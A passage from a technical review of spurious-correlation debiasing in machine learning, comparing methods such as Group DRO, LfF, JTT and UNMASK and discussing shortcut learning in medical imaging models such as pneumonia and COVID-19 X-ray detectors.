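|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | No | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Group upweighting | Yes | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
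| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2% | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| LNL | Yes | 79.2% | 40.6% | 28.6% |
| IRMv1 | Yes | 79.8% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| LfF | No | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

Group DRO gained 8 points on CelebA, which has four groups, and lost 15 on Biased MNIST. All five methods that use labels did worse than standard training on Biased MNIST. In each run there, they received labels for only one of the seven features, and the figures are averages over the seven choices.

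LfF did much better than every other method on Biased MNIST, which suits its assumptions because most of the seven features are simple visual cues and the digit labels are clean. On CelebA, LfF did worse than standard training, although Nam and colleagues had reported a large gain. With their setting of q = 0.7, it classified 86% of blond men correctly but did badly on the other groups, and q = 0.1 worked best. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which an overconfident first network makes the second one overcorrect. The CelebA and GQA results come from single runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

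Shrestha and colleagues also measured how much each model relied on each feature of Biased MNIST, using the gap between its accuracy on examples that fit the feature's bias and on examples that conflict with it. Group upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi had small gaps for the feature whose labels they received and large gaps for the six hidden features.

Digit position was an exception. The gap was only 2 to 9 points even when position was hidden, probably because this type of network makes little use of position. Adding layers that give the network each pixel's position raised the gap to between 11 and 26 points. A model's architecture therefore affects which biases it learns, and a more capable network can learn more of them.

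None of the five methods beat standard training at any stage as labels were added one feature at a time, from the most harmful feature up to all seven. Seven features with ten values each define ten million groups, so nearly all of them are empty.

A similar difficulty arose on GQA, where it is unclear how to define the groups. Standard training scored 44.8%.

| Groups defined by | Number of groups | Group DRO | IRMv1 |
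|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whether the answer is common or rare | 2 | 46.9% | 47.2% |
| Type of answer | 115 | 10.8% | 40.4% |
| Answer | 1,833 | 28.6% | 35.8% |
| Type of answer and main concept in the question | 133,328 | 19.4% | 33.8% |

Both methods beat standard training only with the two-group definition. The test score uses the same definition, so even these small gains required knowing how the methods would be scored.

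### Correcting one bias when there are several

Hidden biases explain why correcting one feature of Biased MNIST might achieve little, but not why accuracy fell. It may have fallen because correcting one bias can increase a model's reliance on another, an effect that Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which the background and a second object both correlate with the type of car, and ImageNet-W, a version of the ImageNet test that measures reliance on watermarks. They found that ImageNet models use watermarks as well as texture and background.

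On both datasets, correcting one bias made models rely more on others. Vision models, including large pretrained ones, struggled with several biases at once regardless of their architecture, training data or form of supervision. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found the same problem in methods designed to prevent reliance on biased cues. Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, reduces several biases without making models rely more on others. Researchers have since found that correcting one bias can similarly increase reliance on others in reward models.

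*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives conditions for the effect in a simple linear model whose features are independent given the label. Suppose a car's shape multiplies the odds of the correct type by 4, and the background and the object each multiply the odds of the type they indicate by 9. A correction then makes the model ignore the object. The table gives the model's odds of the correct type.

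| Image | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usual background and object | 324 to 1 | 36 to 1 |
| Only the object is unusual | 4 to 1 | 36 to 1 |
| Only the background is unusual | 4 to 1 | 4 to 9 |
| Both are unusual | 4 to 81 | 4 to 9 |

Before the correction, the model misclassifies only cars for which both cues are unusual. Afterwards, it misclassifies every car on an unusual background, because the usual object no longer offsets a misleading background. A test that varies only the background would make the model seem to rely on it more than before, although the background still multiplies the odds by 9.

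Average accuracy over the four kinds of image falls from 75% to 50%. A similar effect may have contributed to Group DRO's poor result on Biased MNIST, though Shrestha and colleagues did not test this.

Alavi proves that in this model, correcting more features never makes the worst group do worse, even if other groups do. Every group is classified correctly once the core feature outweighs the uncorrected biased features combined. In the example, this requires correcting both the background and the object. With a stronger core feature, correcting just one could be enough.

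The proof assumes that a correction removes a feature's influence completely. When Alavi edited half of the training examples in a simulation, 35% of the predicted losses in particular groups occurred. In practice, the size of the effect therefore depends on how thorough the correction is.

### Group labels in the validation data

A method that trains without group labels can still need them for choosing a model. Developers usually train many models with different settings and stopping times, then keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data. They can calculate that accuracy only if the validation examples have group labels, so someone must already know the biased feature.

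Using group labels to select models is common. Park and colleagues chose every method's final model this way, even for methods that use no group labels in training. For this reason, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists JTT and EIIL separately from methods that use no group labels at all.

To see how much the choice matters, Shrestha and colleagues varied the measure they used for selection:

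Acc(α) = Σ_g p_g^α Acc_g / Σ_g p_g^α,

where p_g is group g's share of the data and Acc_g is the accuracy on it. With α = 1, this is ordinary average accuracy. With α = 0, all groups count equally, and with a negative α, rare groups count most. They trained nine versions of each method and selected among them with values of α from −1 to 2.

On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied most for group upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi, the three label-based methods that had improved on standard training. It varied least for IRMv1 and LNL, which had not improved on standard training. A developer who could not measure accuracy on the rare group might therefore have missed much of the benefit of the successful methods.

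*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) collects results that show how much validation labels help even standard training. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | No | No | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Standard training | No | Yes | 86.7% | 77.8% |
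| JTT | No | Yes | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Logit correction | No | Yes | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| MaskTune | No | No | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| uLA | No | No | 86.1% | 86.5% |

When validation labels were used to select the model, standard training matched JTT on Waterbirds and came within about 3 points of it on CelebA. Most of JTT's apparent advantage over ordinary training could therefore come from model selection. However, the figures come from several papers with different training procedures, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

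The last row is the method that Tsirigotis and colleagues propose, which replaces group labels with the predictions of a biased model in both training and selection:

1. Pretrain a network on images without labels, then fit a linear classifier to its representation. This simple classifier should rely mainly on the biased feature.
2. Train a second model, starting from the pretrained network. During training, add η log p(y | ŷ) to its score for each label y, where ŷ is the biased classifier's prediction and η sets the strength of the correction. This works much like a product of experts.
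3. Group the validation examples by their true label and the biased classifier's prediction. Choose the settings with the best average or worst accuracy over these groups.

Without any group labels, uLA raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.2% to 86.5%, only 2.4 points below Group DRO, although its results varied by several points between runs. The Waterbirds result is less informative about selection because that dataset's validation set is balanced. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the validation score correlated at 0.82 with accuracy on balanced test data. The correlation was 0.69 when the biased classifier came from ordinary supervised training. Such a classifier can fit all the training examples, and it then makes too few errors to reveal the groups.

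This approach still depends on the biased feature being easier to learn. If the core feature is easier, both the training correction and the selection rule favour a model that relies on the bias, and the validation score still looks good.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Some combinations of label and biased feature may be missing from the training data. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this case with photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object. The task was to recognise the object's shape. The training data included every shape and every colour, but each shape appeared in only two to five of the six colours. In the test data, all combinations were equally common.

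A model that handles familiar combinations perfectly and fails on all new ones would score 33% with two colours per shape, 50% with three, 67% with four and 83% with five.

| Method | 2 colours per shape | 3 colours | 4 colours | 5 colours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| Group DRO | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| JTT | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
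| Logit correction | 31.3% | 45.0% | 61.7% | 94.6% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

Group DRO used the colour labels but still did no better than standard training, because reweighting cannot increase the influence of a group with no examples. Group labels for validation would not have helped either, since the validation data also lacked those combinations.

uLA did much better than the other methods, but mostly not because it identified the bias. It fell well short of a version that received the true colours, and Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute its advantage over the other methods to its pretraining without labels. Missing combinations are likely to be common in any dataset with many features.

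### Biases that are weaker than those in benchmarks

In Waterbirds and similar test beds, nearly every example has a feature that strongly predicts its label. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that real biases are usually weaker and affect fewer examples. They measure the magnitude of the bias for a feature value a by

KL(P(y), P(y | b = a)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label frequencies overall and among examples with that value. If two labels are equally common, a value that indicates the correct label 95% of the time has a magnitude of 0.83, and one that does so 60% of the time has a magnitude of 0.02. The prevalence of the bias is the share of examples whose feature value has a magnitude above some threshold.

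With a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 100% in the usual benchmarks. It was 8% for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 15% for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a set of risk scores for criminal defendants. Kuang and colleagues also explain why high prevalence should be unusual. If men almost always appeared with skateboards and women almost never did, men would have to be about as common in the data as skateboards. This argument does not depend on COCO and COMPAS, which are limited evidence about real data because they are only two datasets and have well-known biases.

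They then varied the bias in Colored MNIST and measured accuracy on balanced test data. DiD is their modification of existing methods.

| Training data | Standard training | LfF | LfF with DiD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong bias in most examples | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Strong bias in few examples | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Weak bias in few examples | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| No bias | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

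LfF helped only when strong bias affected most examples. In the other cases, it lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. Most examples in those cases have no biased feature, so LfF's first network has to learn to classify them from the digit's shape. Its loss on them is then low, so LfF gives them little weight when it trains the second network, depriving that network of much of the useful data.

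DiD prevents this by damaging the core feature in the first network's input. It shuffles patches in images to destroy shapes, and shuffles the words in text. This mostly removed the harm to LfF, but it requires knowing roughly what the core feature is. Without that knowledge, a developer might remove the bias instead, for example by shuffling words when word order is the misleading cue.

The improved version did not clearly beat standard training when the bias was weak or rare. With a strong bias in few examples, it classified 90.6% of bias-conflicting images correctly, compared with 85.2% for standard training. In the same setting on corrupted CIFAR-10, however, it scored 54.8%, compared with 55.9% for standard training.

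DiD also improved JTT on datasets with naturally occurring biases. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | MNLI | CivilComments | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 76.4% | 50.9% | 45.6% |
| JTT | 73.0% | 59.5% | 73.1% |
| JTT with DiD | 75.7% | 65.9% | 81.6% |
| Group DRO | 78.7% | 80.2% | 91.5% |

On MNLI, JTT did worse than standard training even with DiD, although Liu and colleagues had reported a gain of almost 5 points from JTT. Standard training scored 67.9% in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 76.4% in Kuang and colleagues' experiments, which left much less room for improvement. Kuang and colleagues have an interest in showing that existing methods need improvement, but their low scores for LfF on weakly biased data fit its known weakness when the core feature is easy to learn.

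### Scarce data and unreliable selection

In medicine and other fields where errors are costly, training data may be scarce and the bias very strong. Delzer and Bender designed their 2026 comparison to imitate these conditions. They used five image datasets:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Biased feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Whether a small square is bright or dark | Brightness of the background |
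| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains a tumour | Colour cast that depends on the hospital |
| Follicles | Developmental stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Every dataset except Follicles has two constructed versions, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the biased feature matches the label for 98% of the images in each class, so each class has only 8 bias-conflicting images for training and 2 for validation. In the asymmetric version, the biased feature is evenly split in one class and takes the same value in 98% of the other, which leaves one rare group of 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles has 1,507 images with a naturally occurring bias.

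In earlier experiments, Group DRO and DFR often had access to hundreds of examples from rare groups or to balanced validation data. Here, the validation data had the same bias as the training data. On the symmetric version of Squares, standard training reached 97.5% average accuracy on the validation data but only 1.8% on the worst group in the test data.

Delzer and Bender tried five corrections on each biased model: Group DRO, DFR, and three methods that use explanations of the model's decisions. Two of these three, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate which direction in the network's internal representation corresponds to the biased feature. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to it.

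CFKD, the last method, makes small changes to each image until the model changes its prediction, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If the true class hasn't changed, the model has relied on an irrelevant feature, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

All the methods except CFKD need group labels. Delzer and Bender tested them with true labels and with labels inferred using SpRAy. SpRAy maps the features that influenced the model's decision on each image, then clusters similar maps. A person inspects the clusters and decides which ones reflect the bias.

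SpRAy gave usable labels in only five of the nine cases. The table averages the accuracy over groups and then over cases.

| Method | True labels, all nine cases | True labels, five cases | Inferred labels, same five cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
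| CFKD, without group labels | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Even with true labels, Group DRO and DFR gained only 7 and 4 points on average, partly because of how the comparison was designed. Both methods started from networks that already classified nearly all their training images correctly, which left little loss to reduce. DFR also had to refit the last layer on training images, usually 32 of them, although Kirichenko and colleagues recommend held-out data. On Follicles, where it had 93 images per group, DFR raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, second only to CFKD.

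The inferred labels were nearly perfect on Squares but much worse when the biased feature was harder to see. On the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, only 6 of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. On CelebA Blond, it tended to group pictures by background colour instead of gender, and on Camelyon17 it picked out a black bar that appeared in some images. The background colour and the black bar may be real biases that nobody had planned to test.

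Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to adjust many settings and inspect the clusters by eye. They doubt that someone who did not already know the bias could have produced the same labels. The results with inferred labels are therefore probably better than a developer would get when the bias is unknown.

Choosing the final model was the other main difficulty. For every method except CFKD, the final model was the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation data. In the symmetric datasets, that average covers two groups of 98 images and two groups of 2. One error in a small group therefore lowers the average by 12.5 percentage points, compared with about a quarter of a point for an error in a large group.

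A poor model with 30% true accuracy on a group of two images has a 9% chance of getting both right by luck. Among 20 such models whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 85%. A good model with 80% accuracy on the group gets at least one of the two images wrong 36% of the time. Searching through more settings therefore makes selecting a bad model more likely.

The experiments show several such mistakes. On the asymmetric version of CelebA Blond, the validation results favoured applying P-ClArC after the first layer of the network, but applying it after the sixth worked best on the test data. On Follicles, P-ClArC reached 76.6% with true labels and 78.3% with inferred ones. The score with true labels was lower because of the setting chosen on the validation data; another setting would have given 81.1%.

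RR-ClArC was especially vulnerable because it has many settings and is sensitive to them. On the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, its accuracy was 68.7% with true labels and 57.0% with inferred ones. Yet another candidate trained with inferred labels would have done about as well as the best model trained with true labels. The main harm came from wrong validation labels, which led to the selection of the wrong model. On Follicles with inferred labels, choosing by validation accuracy was little better than choosing at random. Group DRO was more consistent, probably because Delzer and Bender tried far fewer settings for it.

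*ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports a related result for methods that aim to do well on many groups at once. Choosing settings by worst-group loss improved results for the worst group with 26,000 training examples, but with 260 it was unreliable and sometimes led to a higher worst-group loss than choosing by total loss. However, choosing by total loss favours a biased model when the validation data contain the bias, as the earlier worked example showed. Collecting more examples of the rare groups would help, but a developer has to know what those groups are.

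### Teachers and edited examples

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of Delzer and Bender's nine cases. It was the only method to improve results on CelebA Blond substantially, from 76.2% to 87.2% on the asymmetric version. CFKD needs no group labels, but its teacher was a second model trained on data with equal numbers of examples from every group, so the teacher had information that the other methods lacked. The teacher stood in for a human expert, who would have had to judge four altered images for each original, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images.

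An expert can make these judgements even when the bias is unknown, but must be able to recognise the true class in unusual images. The software must also produce realistic images. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause because they lacked the expertise to judge the altered tissue images. Bender helped develop CFKD, so other researchers need to confirm its success.

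Alavi's method, PEEL, also uses edited examples. It proposes edits that should not affect the label, such as replacing the background, and measures how much each one changes the model's output. It then trains the model to give the same answer before and after the influential edits. One version finds candidate edits by comparing examples the model gets wrong or is unsure about with those it classifies confidently and correctly.

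This version used the model's mistakes to choose edits from a library that included the right ones for each benchmark. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it beat methods that use group labels. A developer who didn't know the bias would lack much of the knowledge built into this library. With automatically generated edits, the method beat standard training on five of six benchmarks but did less well than with exact edits.

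Generated edits can accidentally change the core feature, and the automatic check may miss this. In Alavi's linear model, suppose the core feature predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, and one biased feature that no edit covers does so 90% of the time. The correction then works for every group only if fewer than about 5.6% of the accepted edits have changed the core feature. If the edits cover every biased feature, the limit rises to 50%. A developer can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of the edits by hand, but can't tell from that sample whether an uncovered bias remains.

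## Biases found in real datasets and deployed systems, and automated searches for them

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the bias before they trained the model. In real cases, researchers often start with a trained model whose results look suspicious and have to work out which cue it uses. That cue can be one that nobody had thought to list.

### Hospital signatures in pneumonia X-rays

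Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC measures how often a randomly drawn patient with pneumonia is ranked above a randomly drawn patient without it. Given these rates, in nearly three-quarters of such pairs from the combined test set, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly.

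Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two sources. Heatmaps showed that it used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

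The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana mainly reflects an internal test score inflated by pooling the data, rather than damage to the network. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than within either hospital. It also did better in Indiana than networks trained on one hospital's data, which scored 0.725 and 0.756 there.

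Zech and colleagues then resampled the training data so that the two sources differed only in how common pneumonia was, with an overall rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

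Equal rates removed the gap, and the network did better in Indiana than any network trained on unequal rates. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Equalising the rates corrects a known bias, and it was possible only after someone had identified the hospital as the problem. Zech and colleagues used it to establish the cause, not to produce a better detector. The balanced network still scored lower in Indiana than the one trained on all the data, which had many more images.

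Balancing by hospital would have missed a second bias. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

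### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. Many took their positive images from one collection, made up largely of figures from scientific publications, and their negative images from another, such as the NIH's. Any systematic difference between the two collections then predicted the label perfectly.

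DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The models lost half their predictive performance. Simpler networks had the same drop. So did networks tested with cases counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. This makes it unlikely that the models had learned real signs that were merely harder to see in the Spanish images.

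DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps to identify the cues, and these often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. They also trained a pair of generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the appearance of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

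A direct test confirmed the role of the markers. Swapping them between a positive and a negative image lowered the model's odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by a factor of about 280 and raised them for the negative image by a factor of about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. These figures come from a single pair of images, so they show how strong the effect can be but not how often a marker determines the prediction.

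The positive and negative images in the Spanish data came from the same region, though partly from different hospitals and periods. Models trained on them still did well on new images from their own source but badly on images from elsewhere.

Tests on outside data can miss shortcuts that also work on that data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and that patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in both. A model that relies on such a cue keeps its accuracy on the outside data, so some of the performance that remained in the outside test may also come from shortcuts.

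DeGrave and colleagues recommended better data collection and did not present a corrected model. When every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, reweighting cannot help because two of the four combinations of label and source contain no images. A method that removes all information about the source would also remove all information about the label.

*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attempt to clean such data by hand. The researchers avoided mixing children with adults, left out low-resolution images taken from PDF files and cropped each image to the lungs. The networks still detected differences between the sources, which the researchers could only guess at. One guess was that hospitals had reserved particular X-ray machines for COVID-19 wards.

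### A source tag on pictures of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a bias in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The paper compares a neural network with a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising the local patterns in an image. Both recognised horses well. Heatmaps showed that the neural network relied on the horse and its rider, while the older classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

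The classifier stopped recognising the horse when the tag was cut out, and changed its answer from "car" to "horse" when the tag was pasted onto a picture of a Ferrari. The neural network's answers barely changed when the tag was missing, so the same flaw in the data affected one model and not the other. Lapuschkin and colleagues expected the classifier to fail on real-world images without tags, but they did not measure the drop in performance on outside photographs or retrain the classifier.

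### Linked biomarkers in cancer pathology

A more recent case involves tumour biomarkers, which are molecular features, such as gene mutations, that can guide treatment. Finding them normally takes a molecular test, but researchers hope a network can infer them faster and more cheaply from an image of the tissue. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) found that the training data for such models contain strong dependencies between biomarkers, and between biomarkers and features such as tumour grade. According to CLP Magazine, the study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers.

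The researchers exposed the problem by testing models within subgroups of patients who shared a related biomarker or tumour grade. The Pathologist reports that accuracy often dropped substantially within these subgroups. For example, suppose half of all tumours have mutation B, and mutation A occurs in 80% of those and in 20% of the rest. A model that recognises only B then predicts A with 80% accuracy and an AUC of 0.80. Among tumours with B, however, its AUC for A is 0.50, no better than guessing.

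Testing within subgroups does not require data from another hospital, and it can reveal shortcuts that an outside test would miss because the same dependency holds there. But someone has to choose the subgroups, and a dependency on something nobody recorded would not show up.

This work did not lead to a corrected model either. The researchers concluded that current models cannot replace molecular tests, but Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology — or hidden bias?* reports that they see a possible role for the models in triage. A model that recognises B may be good enough for triage wherever A and B occur together as often as in the training data.

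### Research models and systems in clinical use

All four cases concern research models, so they are not evidence that a misleading cue harmed patients. Zech and colleagues reproduced a published network, DeGrave and colleagues imitated published ones, and Dawood and colleagues describe the pathology models as alternatives that researchers are still exploring. According to *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, a systematic review of models that detect COVID-19 in chest images found that flaws and biases made them unsuitable for clinical use.

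Similar technology is in clinical use, however. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) reports that regulators in the United States and the European Union have approved more than 100 tools that predict a label directly from an image of a whole tissue slide. The research cases are a reason to check such tools for shortcuts, but they do not show how many of the tools rely on them.

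Developers can plan for the biases they expect. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025), the study protocol for a system that grades prostate biopsies, names the scanner as an important confounder before the validation begins. Clinics differed in how they sampled patients and which scanners they used, so a model could learn to associate a scanner's colours with a more severe grade. The scanner is a known bias, whereas the inverted colours at Mount Sinai were unknown until someone looked.

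The published cases also can't show how many biases remain unfound. Researchers noticed each of these because it left a trace, such as lower accuracy on other data or a heatmap that highlighted the wrong part of the image. A bias that also holds in the other data and sits in a plausible part of the image leaves neither trace. There is no count of the models that researchers examined without finding a bias, so one cannot work out how common such biases are.

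### Clustering explanations and labeling internal features

Looking at heatmaps one by one takes too long for a large dataset, and a person can easily miss a cue that matters for only some images. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy to sort the heatmaps first:

1. For each image, divide the model's output score among the pixels, so that the pixels' shares add up to the score.
2. Measure how similar the resulting heatmaps are, and connect each one to its closest neighbours.
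3. Divide this network of connections into clusters, each of which should represent one way of reaching the answer.
4. Have a person inspect the clusters and decide which ones reflect a misleading cue.

SpRAy produced four clusters for the older classifier's horse pictures. One contained horses with riders, one contained hurdles and other riding equipment, and two contained source tags, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

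It also revealed a fault in the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They had introduced a bias while preparing the data, by padding the edges of the pictures to make them square, as the network required. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly a uniform blue, and the network used it to recognise the class. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's predictions.

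Delzer and Bender point out that SpRAy can also cluster explanations from a network's deeper layers, which can separate cues that overlap in the image, such as texture and colour cast. But in their comparison, SpRAy performed poorly when features were complex or groups were severely imbalanced.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, searched a network's internal features instead of its individual decisions. They used a network trained to resist small changes to its input, because the features in the last layers of such networks tend to correspond to things a person can recognise. For each of 232 classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they selected the five features that contributed most to predicting the class. For each feature, five crowd workers saw the images that activated it most strongly, with the relevant areas highlighted, and judged whether the feature belonged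 to the main object, another object or the background.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be outside the main object, such as fingers for the class "band aid", and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one such feature. The judgements also held for other images that activated the same feature, so a few pictures per feature were enough to mark the relevant areas in more than 50,000 images.

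Singla and Feizi used these marked areas to test standard networks by adding noise to one area at a time. For the class "drake", noise in any of the areas outside the bird lowered one network's accuracy by more than 40 points, while noise on the bird lowered it by less than 5. Across all classes, four standard networks were about as sensitive to the surroundings as to the objects.

The method does not depend on the model's errors, so unlike JTT and similar methods, it can find a cue that the model uses successfully on all the available data. However, it covers only five features per class, and Singla and Feizi warn that it may miss cues without a location in the image, such as a person's gender or race. They also call a feature spurious if it is not part of the object, which is not how this report defines a biased feature. For example, fingers may appear next to plasters just as often in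 deployment as in training, and a model that uses them would then lose no accuracy.

### UNMASK: from proposed patterns to retraining

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the whole process for text, from finding a cue to retraining the model. Each candidate cue is a short piece of program code that returns true or false for any input, for example "the hypothesis contains a negation word". The same code then serves at every later stage:

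1. **Propose.** The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels. It proposes patterns that recur but are not needed for the task, and writes the code for each.
2. **Repair and merge.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if not. The system merges patterns that have similar descriptions and apply to mostly the same examples.
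3. **Filter.** The system tests each pattern for an association with a label on 70% of the sample, correcting for the large number of tests. The association must appear again in the remaining 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision go forward.
4. **Check for use.** Among examples where a pattern points to the wrong label, the trained classifier should choose that label more often than it does on examples without the pattern.
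5. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without knowing what it should be. The pattern passes if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the effect is statistically significant.
6. **Retrain.** Each surviving pattern divides the training data into groups by label and by whether the pattern is present. Existing correction methods then use these groups or patterns.

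GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns in 5,000 examples from MNLI. Merging and repair left 172, and filtering reduced those to ten. The editing test confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten, with the average effect of the edits on BERT.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in the label's probability, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
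| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

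A strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it, as Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row, but that row is weak evidence for the claim. The pattern's estimated effect on BERT is larger than that of two patterns that passed. It failed because it is rare and the test had only 27 edited examples, which by their own calculation gave the test about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

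A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. But an edit usually removes every known pattern in the example at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

The test can also underestimate a classifier's reliance on negation. In one example from Ravuru and Srivastava, the edit replaces "neither" and "no one knows" in the hypothesis with "cannot" and "unknown". The instructions to GPT-4o ruled out such substitutes, but the code counts the negation as gone because "cannot" is not on its list. A classifier that responds to negation in general would hardly react to this edit.

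### Gains from the patterns UNMASK found

Using the patterns in a product of experts combined with group weighting raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, from 52.4% to 65.0%. RoBERTa, which started at 74.5%, gained 4.1 points. BERT still misclassified most of the non-entailments, getting 55.5% right in the lexical-overlap subset, 19.3% in the subsequence subset and 34.7% in the constituent subset.

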